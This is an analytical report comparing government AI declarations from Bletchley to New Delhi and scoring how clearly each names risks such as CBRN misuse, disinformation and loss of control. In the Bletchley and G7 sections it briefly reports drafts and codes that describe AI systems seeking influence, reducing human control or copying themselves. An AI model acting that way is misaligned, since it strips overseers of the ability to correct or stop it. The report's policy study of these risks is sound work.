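# Which AI risks rival geopolitical blocs agree on: the declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi compared

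## Declarations, blocs and how to tell real agreement from shared wording

Since 2023, governments have issued a series of joint texts on artificial intelligence (AI): summit declarations, statements by groups of allied states, and United Nations General Assembly resolutions. Many of these texts describe risks from AI, and their descriptions overlap. It is harder to establish whether this overlap amounts to agreement between geopolitical rivals.

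In February 2026 the United States, China and Russia endorsed the New Delhi declaration, the closing text of an AI summit that India hosted. Nine months later a UN General Assembly committee split 79 to 57 over a Russian draft on AI governance, after objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The governments may have agreed in February and fallen out by November, but neither event is probably a good measure of what they think about AI's dangers, because of how such texts come about.

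### How governments write a declaration

A declaration is a political text that states endorse by putting their names to it, without taking on legal obligations. No parliament ratifies it, and a government that loses interest can stop mentioning it. The full title of the Council of the EU's file for New Delhi, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), includes the phrase "approval of a non-binding instrument".

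A treaty obliges each party, under international law, to keep its commitments to the others. A state usually joins by signing the treaty and then ratifying it at home. A UN General Assembly resolution is a formal decision by a standing body in which all 193 member states have a vote, but on most subjects it is only a recommendation. The Assembly can set up a UN panel on AI, for example, but it cannot oblige China or the United States to test a model.

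The host's officials normally draft a summit declaration, circulate it and collect objections. Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets and must resolve every bracket before the text is final. The objecting government may relent, or someone may find a vaguer phrase. Deleting the words is often quickest, because any state can refuse to endorse the declaration. The text therefore tends towards what the most reluctant participant will accept, provided the host wants that participant's endorsement.

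France went ahead with its Paris summit statement in February 2025 without the United States or the United Kingdom, though 61 countries backed it, including China and India, according to The Wire's *Paris AI Summit*. India put more weight on numbers. Officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft of its declaration on 10 February 2026 as Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The draft differs from the final text almost only in spelling and grammar, but its list of endorsers was still a placeholder, "A, B and C". On the summit's last day, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had more than 70 names and hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

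### Consensus and recorded votes

The UN adopts a text by consensus, without a vote, when no state objects strongly enough to ask for one. If even one state requests a recorded vote, the UN holds one and publishes each state's yes, no or abstention.

One state's request for a vote can determine whether a General Assembly text is recorded as consensus. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that in August 2025 members adopted by consensus the terms for a 40-expert scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. A routine text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, would also have passed by consensus at that meeting, but the United States called for a recorded vote. The text passed 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions and only the United States voting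 against.

In the Assembly's next session, the United States asked for a vote on the AI panel. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. We can't tell from the consensus of August 2025 whether the United States had disliked the panel all along and let it pass, or changed its mind within months.

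Recorded votes carry more information, though not always about risk, because states also weigh who wrote a resolution and which UN body it strengthens. In the November 2026 committee vote, Canada described its objections as mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the draft would prejudge a separate UN process. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, relays Moscow's account that Russia had already cut the most contentious provisions and that some states still opposed language about technology concentrating in the hands of a few companies and countries. Even in that account, only one of the disputed points was a danger of AI. The rest concerned development aid and UN institutions. The 79 to 57 split therefore probably overstates disagreement about risks, much as the New Delhi list overstates agreement.

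Voting records also contain mistakes. Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia later said they had meant to vote in favour of a text, according to a note in a 2025 committee record (United Nations, 2025).

### The blocs, and the states in two camps

A bloc is a group of states that usually coordinate their positions on AI. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part in G7 meetings, and the group's partners include Australia and South Korea. BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia. The leaders' declaration of BRICS (2025) also lists ten partner countries, including Belarus and Vietnam.

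Some states belong to both camps, and India is the clearest case. At its AI summit in February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance for semiconductor supply chains that Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes as a counter to Chinese AI efforts. India also chaired BRICS that year. In May, BRICS ministers welcomed the Indian summit and recommitted their governments to the bloc's own statement on AI governance (NDTV, 2026). In September, BRICS leaders met in New Delhi and adopted a broad joint declaration with a passage on AI (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). This declaration shares the name New Delhi Declaration with the AI summit's text. On 15 November India signed the San Francisco Declaration, a Pax Silica text on protecting AI supply chains. The United Arab Emirates, another BRICS member,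 signed it too, according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026).

Indian commentary presents this as policy rather than indecision. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026), for example, refers to an AI path between Washington and Beijing. An Indian endorsement alone is therefore weak evidence of what either bloc thinks.

The table shows which of six governments endorsed each of the main texts.

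| Text | Date | Host | US | EU | UK | China | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct (G7) | October 2023 | Japan | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | UK | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | May 2024 | South Korea and UK | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | South Korea and UK | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
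| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | France | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance | July 2025 | Brazil | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| New Delhi declaration (AI summit) | February 2026 | India | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BRICS New Delhi Declaration | September 2026 | India | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica) | November 2026 | US | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |

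A "no" can mean that a government declined to endorse a text or that it had no opportunity to. The United States and the United Kingdom attended the Paris summit but declined to endorse its statement. Russia was not invited to Bletchley, and non-members do not endorse G7 or BRICS texts. The comparison omits UN resolutions because a text adopted by consensus has no list of endorsers, and because the EU is a UN observer without a vote.

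Of the declarations compared here, only Bletchley and New Delhi were endorsed by both the United States and China, and only New Delhi by both the United States and Russia. This is limited evidence of what rivals jointly accept. Still, the New Delhi declaration had broad support, with endorsements from every G7 state and every BRICS member except South Africa.

### Nine risks and four levels

The dangers that governments raise in these texts fall, with some forcing, under nine headings.

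- CBRN misuse: people use AI to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Cyber misuse: people use AI to break into, disrupt or damage computer systems. Protecting AI systems themselves from attack is a separate matter, although the word "security" covers both.
- Loss of control: AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain it.
- AI in nuclear command and control: AI enters the procedures and systems through which leaders order and launch nuclear weapons.
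- Autonomous weapons: weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.
- Disinformation: people use AI to make or spread false content, including faked images and voices.
- Bias and rights: AI systems discriminate, or governments and companies use them to invade privacy and curb other rights.
- Jobs: automation removes work or makes it worse.
- Concentration: a few companies or states hold most of the computing power, data and leading models.

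"Catastrophic risk", the possibility of harm on a very large scale such as mass deaths, describes severity and is not a tenth heading. It applies most naturally to the first four headings, though a cyberattack can also be only a nuisance. A government can discuss misuse without conceding that the result might be catastrophic, so the two are worth tracking separately.

A four-step naming level measures how far a text goes on each risk, which matters as much as whether the text mentions the risk. The sample sentences are invented, and all concern loss of control.

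- Level 0, absent: "AI will bring prosperity to all peoples."
- Level 1, implied: "AI systems should be safe and trustworthy throughout their lifecycle."
- Level 2, named: "Advanced AI systems may escape human control."
- Level 3, named with an agreed action: "Because advanced AI systems may escape human control, we will test for this before release and share the results."

Most of the hard scoring decisions are between 0 and 1. Almost any sentence about "trustworthy" AI implies some danger, and a generous reader could find all nine risks in it. Level 1 therefore requires wording that points towards the particular risk. A promise to retrain workers qualifies because it implies a worry about jobs, but general praise of trust does not. The sample sentence for level 1 qualifies narrowly, because "safe" describes how the system behaves, and another reader might score it 0. Level 3 also needs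 care, since an agreed action can be as slight as a promise to keep talking.

### What the scores can miss

Governments can use the same word and mean different things by it, as they do with "sovereignty". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the New Delhi summit that real AI sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", and he offered American technology as the base. Russia's UN draft called for stronger digital sovereignty alongside technology transfer to developing countries. The American delegate who objected to the UN panel said she did so "with sovereignty in mind". The New Delhi declaration includes a phrase about respecting national sovereignty, which each of these governments could endorse without changing its position. "Human control" and "security", which are closer to the risks at issue, present the same problem.

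A level of 0 is also ambiguous, since a declaration may be silent on a risk because nobody cared about it or because one government refused to see it in print. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates in New Delhi had discussed loss of control and other dangers "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", yet none of it reached the official outcome. The draft of 10 February already lacked any mention of loss of control, so last-minute bargaining at the summit did not remove it. India may never have included it, or some government may have had it struck out earlier. Only earlier drafts or negotiators' accounts can show which.

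A government can endorse a declaration without committing to much. On the Friday of the New Delhi summit, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). By the next day, the United States was on the list of endorsers. The two positions are compatible because the declaration consists largely of voluntary initiatives that its endorsers "take note of". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures, which seems about right. The endorsement is evidence of the kind of cooperation the United States will tolerate, but only weak evidence of which risks worry it.

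Separate statements that name the same risk are stronger evidence of agreement than a joint text in which both blocs accepted a third party's wording. If BRICS leaders name a risk in a statement that no Western government helped to draft, and G7 leaders name the same risk in one of theirs, neither group was merely going along with a host. An agreed action is also better evidence than a named risk, since outsiders can check later whether anyone carried it out. A recorded vote on a text almost entirely about one risk is better evidence than a vote on a package.

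Evidence of a country's agreement can go out of date. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, along with Russia and North Korea. The US presidency had changed hands between the votes. US support for the Bletchley declaration in 2023 therefore shows the Biden administration's position, but doesn't establish whether the next administration kept it.

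## The Bletchley Declaration of 2023

The UK government held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It was the first joint statement on the risks of the most advanced AI that both the United States and China supported.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, decided that summer to hold the summit. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented him in the preparations, explained the timing to MPs a week after the summit ended, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, which then powered the paid version of ChatGPT. Clifford expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much, and neither governments nor developers could predict what those models would be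 able to do.

British officials kept the agenda narrow. The UK government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set out two categories of risk: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and "loss of control", meaning risks from advanced systems that people would want aligned with their values and intentions. The UK preferred to leave misinformation, discrimination and mass automation mainly to other international bodies, though one of the eight roundtables on the first day dealt with AI's effects on society.

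The guest list was short as well. By early September only six of the EU's 27 member states had invitations, according to UKTN (2023). The list of confirmed attendees, also in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) pages, includes China and Ukraine but not Russia. The list doesn't show whom the UK invited, but Russia probably wasn't, since an invitation 20 months into its full-scale war in Ukraine would surely have caused as much of a row as China's did. Every G7 state endorsed the declaration, as did five of the ten states now in BRICS: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand, a confirmed attendee, added its name only in October 2024.

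### The dispute over inviting China

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed China's invitation in September 2023. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks while excluding one of the leading AI nations. The timing was awkward because, as VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* recounts, the public had just learned of a parliamentary researcher's arrest in March on suspicion of spying for China.

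The loudest objections to inviting China came from Sunak's own party. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak", HuffPost UK reported. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. The Independent quoted her warning that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She argued that the concerns behind the government's earlier decision to phase the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G network applied to the summit too, and that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed there. That last argument has little force against the declaration, which turned out to contain almost nothing a government could breach. Her security argument was stronger, and the UK's plan for the second day partly addressed it.

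Two meetings ran in parallel that day. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired one for ministers from all the countries, including China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. Sunak chaired the other, where "like-minded" governments and AI companies agreed to test new models before release. Wu did not appear in the official photograph, and his ministry confirmed only the next day that he had been present, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry would not tell Reuters why China had stayed out of the testing agreement.

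Clifford told the committee that there had been no disagreement and that the UK had never meant to discuss testing with China, partly because Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and western ones had none inside it. This is the host's account, but it is consistent with earlier remarks. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said the day before the testing session that China's presence might not be appropriate at some meetings. China's absence from the agreement is therefore poor evidence of what Beijing thought about testing.

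### The text, clause by clause

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins mostly with the benefits of AI, from health care to clean energy, and then turns to risks in daily life. The endorsers welcome the recognition that human rights, fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and several other matters need attention. They call this work urgent, but no government commits to any specific action on it. They also note that AI can manipulate content or generate deceptive content.

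The central paragraph defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", together with some narrower systems that could cause harm. Clifford said that the meaning of the term had been contentious before the negotiations. Because the definition is tied to the most advanced models, it does not need revising as they improve, but it leaves open which models it covers at any given time.

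The declaration identifies two kinds of risk, "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means that an AI system does what people meant it to do. The endorsers say they are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. The best-known sentence refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Since "deliberate" corresponds to misuse and "unintentional" to problems of control, a reader can infer that a failure of control might be catastrophic, but the declaration does not state this outright.

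Under the declaration, developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The endorsing governments encourage them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". This transparency need only be "context-appropriate", which leaves developers to decide how open to be. The governments themselves promise to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write national policies that may differ, support an international research network and meet again in 2024.

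### "Issues of control" and "loss of control"

A draft of the declaration dated 16 October, about two weeks before the summit, was blunter. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
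| Weight of misuse and control | "the most significant of these risks" | "substantial risks" |
| Severity | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Systems for which developers answer | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

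Negotiators removed the word "dangerous" throughout, along with a description of an AI system gaining influence at people's expense, but kept "catastrophic". Who asked for the changes is unknown, and Clifford declined to discuss the negotiations. The European Commission probably did not, because documents that Bloomberg saw show it pressing for attention to loss of control. China could have asked for them, but so could the United States or any other participant.

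British officials kept using the stronger phrase, "loss of control". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants recognised misuse, "loss of control" and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. A roundtable titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI" found that current models posed no existential risk, that the evidence could not rule one out for future models, and that a pause in some development might be suitable, according to the notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, spoke of "losing control of AI completely", then said that every nation present had signed a statement about "the nature of all those risks".

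China did not endorse a warning about loss of control. The UK issued the chair's summary in its own name, and no other government endorsed it.

The two phrases commit a government to different things. "Loss of control" implies that people may be unable to get control back. "Issues of control" covers that case and much milder ones, including a chatbot that misreads its instructions. Chinese officials could also fit the milder phrase to their own vocabulary. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the delegation urged stronger "technology risk management and control", which sounds more like a state supervising a technology than a machine escaping its operators. Cui and Chen gave Chinese newspaper readers an even vaguer version in *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?*, translating the clause roughly as "problems of unintentional control" and dropping the reference to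 human intent. They still asked in their headline whether the declaration could prevent an AI mutiny, so the idea of AI escaping human control was not foreign to Chinese readers.

China may not have minded the stronger phrase. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK titled its report on Wu's appearance *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). In 2026 Xi Jinping himself called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI. But a speech in 2026 can't show what Beijing would have accepted in 2023. At Bletchley it accepted that problems of control exist and that advanced AI might do catastrophic harm.

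### What the text left out, and what followed

The declaration does not define the risks. It sets no number of deaths or amount of damage that makes a harm "catastrophic", no test for when an issue of control has arisen, and no threshold of capability or computing power above which a developer must do more. The endorsers took on no obligations and did not mention military AI. The UK government recorded that military use was "not the main subject of discussion", although some participants welcomed a separate summit on it that the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted in February 2023.

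Participants did discuss firmer measures. Some suggested that governments presume a model dangerous, perhaps once it passes a capability threshold, until someone proves it safe. Others wanted government testers involved during a model's training. In the summary, the chair referred these ideas to later summits.

The summit set four things in motion:

- A "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, with the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in the chair. All the countries present, including China, agreed to support it. It later became the International AI Safety Report.
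- A plan for testing models before release, between nine AI companies and a group consisting of the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. The governments intended to share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely, according to the session's outcome statement from the UK government (2023).
- Government institutes for testing advanced models, which the UK and the United States each announced around the time of the summit.
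- Further summits, the first with South Korea about six months later and the next in France.

China had a part in the report and the invitation to keep meeting, but not in the testing plan. British ministers later made this distinction less clear. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) credits "an unprecedented range of attendees" with the testing agreement.

### A breakthrough or a form of words

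Admirers of the declaration saw it as the first time Washington and Beijing had jointly recognised catastrophic AI risk. Sim, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*, reported one expert's hope that AI might, like climate change, help steady relations between the two countries. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, credited British officials with a major diplomatic breakthrough, though he had chaired one of the summit's roundtables. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described growing concern in China's AI community about catastrophic risks after Bletchley, but the summit may not have caused it. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, noted that several Chinese academics at the summit had already signed a call for stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity", which was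 not Beijing's official line.

Sceptics thought the declaration's wording was something anyone could accept. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* argued that what the governments left unsaid would matter more than the non-binding text. Clifford partly conceded the point when he told the committee, "We obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". Xinhua's account of the Chinese position focuses on giving development and security equal weight and developing countries a larger voice, and does not mention catastrophic harm. TASS, the Russian state news agency, also left catastrophic harm out of its report.

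The October draft helps to decide between them. The sceptics are right about control, where the negotiators replaced a clear warning with a vague one. They are less convincing about catastrophe. If governments had wanted only harmless wording, the negotiators would probably have removed "catastrophic" as they did "dangerous", but they kept it. This is evidence of agreement, but not strong evidence, because everyone knew that Sunak wanted the word, and governments gave up very little by conceding an adjective to the host of a non-binding text.

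### Naming levels

| Risk | Level | Basis in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | 2 | Concern about misuse in biotechnology; nothing on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Cyber misuse | 2 | Concern about misuse in cybersecurity |
| Loss of control | 1 | "Unintended issues of control" |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 0 | No mention |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | No mention |
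| Disinformation | 2 | Named as a risk that frontier AI may amplify |
| Bias and rights | 2 | Bias, privacy and human rights named as needing attention |
| Jobs | 1 | Employment listed among the areas of daily life where AI poses risks |
| Concentration | 1 | Support for developing countries' AI capacity |

The Bletchley Declaration names catastrophic severity, which has no level of its own on the scale. The score for loss of control is the most debatable, and a reader who takes "alignment with human intent" as a technical term could reasonably give it a 2. The October draft would clearly have scored a 2. No risk reaches level 3, because the governments promised research and further meetings on frontier AI in general but no action specific to any one risk.

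## The G7's Hiroshima Process

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the leaders of the G7 published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Both came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the leaders had launched in May at their summit in Japan. The G7 governments also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration that week, which, unlike the Hiroshima documents, was negotiated with China.

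The October principles were for developers. In December the G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider package that included the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which extends the same 11 principles to everyone involved in an AI system's lifecycle, as far as they are relevant to each. The code, which describes the risks in more detail, still covers only developers of the most advanced systems.

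The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary. The governments call on developers to take 11 actions and allow each jurisdiction to apply them in its own way. The governments' own main promise is to propose tools for monitoring whether companies follow the code.

### The list of risks

The first action is to find, evaluate and reduce risks. The G7 wants developers to use both internal and independent tests, including red-teaming, in which people attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Developers should test at several stages, above all before release, and pay attention to seven kinds of risk:

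- CBRN weapons, where AI can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors".
- Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The governments add that these can also serve defence, so a developer might want to keep them.
- Health and safety, including a system's "capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure".
- Models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".
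- Harm to society and individuals, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law.
- Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation.
- A chain reaction, set off by one event, whose damage could reach "up to an entire city", or a whole community or field of activity.

The code goes further than the Bletchley Declaration, because an engineer could design a test from most of these items.

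The item on models copying themselves or training other models comes closest to loss of control. A model that copied itself onto other computers would be hard to shut down, and one that trained its successors might pass on unnoticed faults. The code gives neither reason and never mentions people losing control of a system. Training other models is also routine at AI companies, so that part of the item covers ordinary practice as well as alarming cases.

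The chain-reaction item is the closest the code comes to catastrophic risk, a term that does not appear in it. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the item gives a rough idea of scale, but "up to" an entire city is a strange way to describe the worst case because, read literally, it excludes a national disaster.

Developers need only "devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate", and no test result obliges them to withhold a model. Under a separate clause, they should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the clause gives no measure of "substantial". Developers should also take more concrete actions, including publishing red-teaming results, sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and guarding model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it.

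### Why the G7 could be more specific

Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the code fits policies the G7 members already had. Its demands also fall on companies, so no government had to concede much. And the seven are allies, who have less reason than rivals to fear what test results might reveal.

China's absence can't fully explain the difference, though. If China had held governments back, the G7 text should be the more alarming one, yet the word "catastrophic" appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed, and not in the G7 text. The texts also had different purposes, as a code is meant to help developers know what to look for, whereas a summit declaration is mostly meant to explain why leaders have gathered.

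The code's political language is harder for rival blocs to accept than its list of risks. Under the code, developers should respect democracy and the rule of law, and should not build or deploy AI in ways that "undermine democratic values". Its suggested research priorities include "upholding democratic values". In their covering statement, the leaders of the G7 (2023) included the rule of law and democratic values among "our shared principles".

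China uses both terms to describe its own system, so the wording alone might not keep it from endorsing the code. But if it did endorse the code, it would be accepting rules written by seven other governments, and critics could cite them against Chinese companies whose systems censor political speech. China has no comparable problem with testing for biological weapons risks, so that part of the code would be much easier to include in a text with wider support.

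### What companies report

The G7 gave the monitoring job to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 2024 and opened it for reports in February 2025. It published the first 19 reports that April, and the first round eventually produced 25, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

In *Hiroshima AI Process*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, names 17 of the first organizations to submit reports. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, seven Japanese companies and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. None is Chinese. Meta and the French developer Mistral are also absent, so coverage was incomplete even within the G7.

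Chinese companies may not have been able to report, because the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* limit reporting to organisations based in an "eligible jurisdiction". OECD staff check that an organisation meets this condition, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not verify the substance of the report, which is the organisation's own account of its conduct, but they can remove the organisation from the list if the report turns out to be inaccurate.

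The reports seem more informative about methods than about how dangerous any model is. The OECD's review of the first round, summarised in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, found many organisations using more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI-assisted tools. Some reports do cover severe risks. Anthropic's, for example, describes how the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. A telecoms firm or a school has much less to report about such risks.

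The OECD (2026) launched a shorter version of the questionnaire in May 2026, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms. By October, 31 organisations had answered it. Having more such firms report will make the framework more representative of the AI industry, but it probably won't reveal much more about CBRN misuse or self-replication, because information about those risks depends on what a handful of frontier developers disclose.

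### The Friends Group

Japan set up the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support "the spirit" of the process. Habuka and Socol de la Osa count 49 founding members, most of them from the OECD. The group had grown to 69 countries and the EU by August 2026.

Several of them also belong to BRICS or are among its partners. A membership list from October 2025, in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), had 57 countries:

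| | In the Friends Group, October 2025 | Not in the group |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS members | Egypt, India, Indonesia, United Arab Emirates | Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Iran, Russia, South Africa |
| BRICS partners | Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Vietnam | the other six |

Brazil later attended the group's March 2026 meeting in Tokyo as an observer, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

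Vietnam and Laos, both one-party communist states, are members, as are the monarchies of Brunei and the United Arab Emirates. Democratic language evidently doesn't deter every undemocratic government, at least when joining requires so little. This suggests that the G7's ownership of the process may deter China more than the language does.

Membership is poor evidence that a government accepts the code's list of risks. The action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced in Tokyo consists of voluntary workshops, training and help with adopting AI. Only one of the 20 contributions described in its annex, a workshop by the European nonprofit SaferAI, concerns "large-scale risks to society from frontier AI". India can take part without having agreed with the United States or Japan about self-replicating models.

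### From Kananaskis to Evian

The G7 kept the Hiroshima Process, a framework for finding dangers, but repurposed it in part to reassure customers. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the leaders issued a "Statement on AI for Prosperity" and launched a roadmap for AI adoption, in which they planned to use the results of the process "to foster trust". CAIDP had urged the leaders that month to require the termination of AI systems that evade human control, and to replace voluntary commitments with enforceable rules.

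In Montréal that December, the industry and digital ministers of the G7 (2025) described their priorities as "economic competitiveness and prosperity". The G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) replaced the 2023 code's "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI with "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI. Dropping "safe" suited the US administration, which had turned away from the language of AI safety earlier that year, but any member could have proposed the change.

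The G7's digital ministers used the same formula when they met in Paris on 29 May 2026. They did name misuse, both in cyber activity and in developing "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities", but left out nuclear weapons and self-replication, which were both on the 2023 list. They attributed AI's other risks to causes such as design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and promised a "pro-innovation approach". They devoted far more of the declaration to small firms, open models, energy and protecting children online.

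Three weeks later the leaders met at Evian, in France. They adopted nine statements, according to remarks by President Emmanuel Macron that the G7 Research Group published. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, including its effects on labour markets, and asks a group of cyber experts to share more information. It also encourages cybersecurity agencies to continue their discussions. It does not mention CBRN weapons or loss of control.

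On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). The other members suddenly saw how much they depended on Washington, which became a more immediate worry. At Evian the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give those members access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). AI executives joined a session where security threats were also on the agenda. Bitter considers the summit's digital commitments few but substantial, and reports that the leaders agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing models. These could help with dangerous capabilities, though the wording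 doesn't specify any.

The G7 returned to loss of control in the autumn. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about creating an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers then met online on 20 October. The chair's statement covers unintended behaviour that could lead to loss-of-control scenarios, and misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), which relies on the Japanese government's provisional translation. The ministers discussed what developers could do before and after release. They also considered, but did not decide to create, a high-level group to coordinate the G7's response to serious and sudden developments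 in frontier AI.

This refers to loss of control more clearly than anything in the 2023 code, and the United States took part in the meeting. But France issued the statement as chair, much as the UK did with its summary at Bletchley, so it is weaker evidence of American agreement than a text endorsed by all seven would be. The word "safe" has also returned in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, which calls for advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The next sentence of the declaration is about economic, scientific and social progress.

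### Naming levels

| Risk | Code of conduct, October 2023 | Digital ministers, May 2026 | Leaders' growth statement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Cyber misuse | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disinformation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
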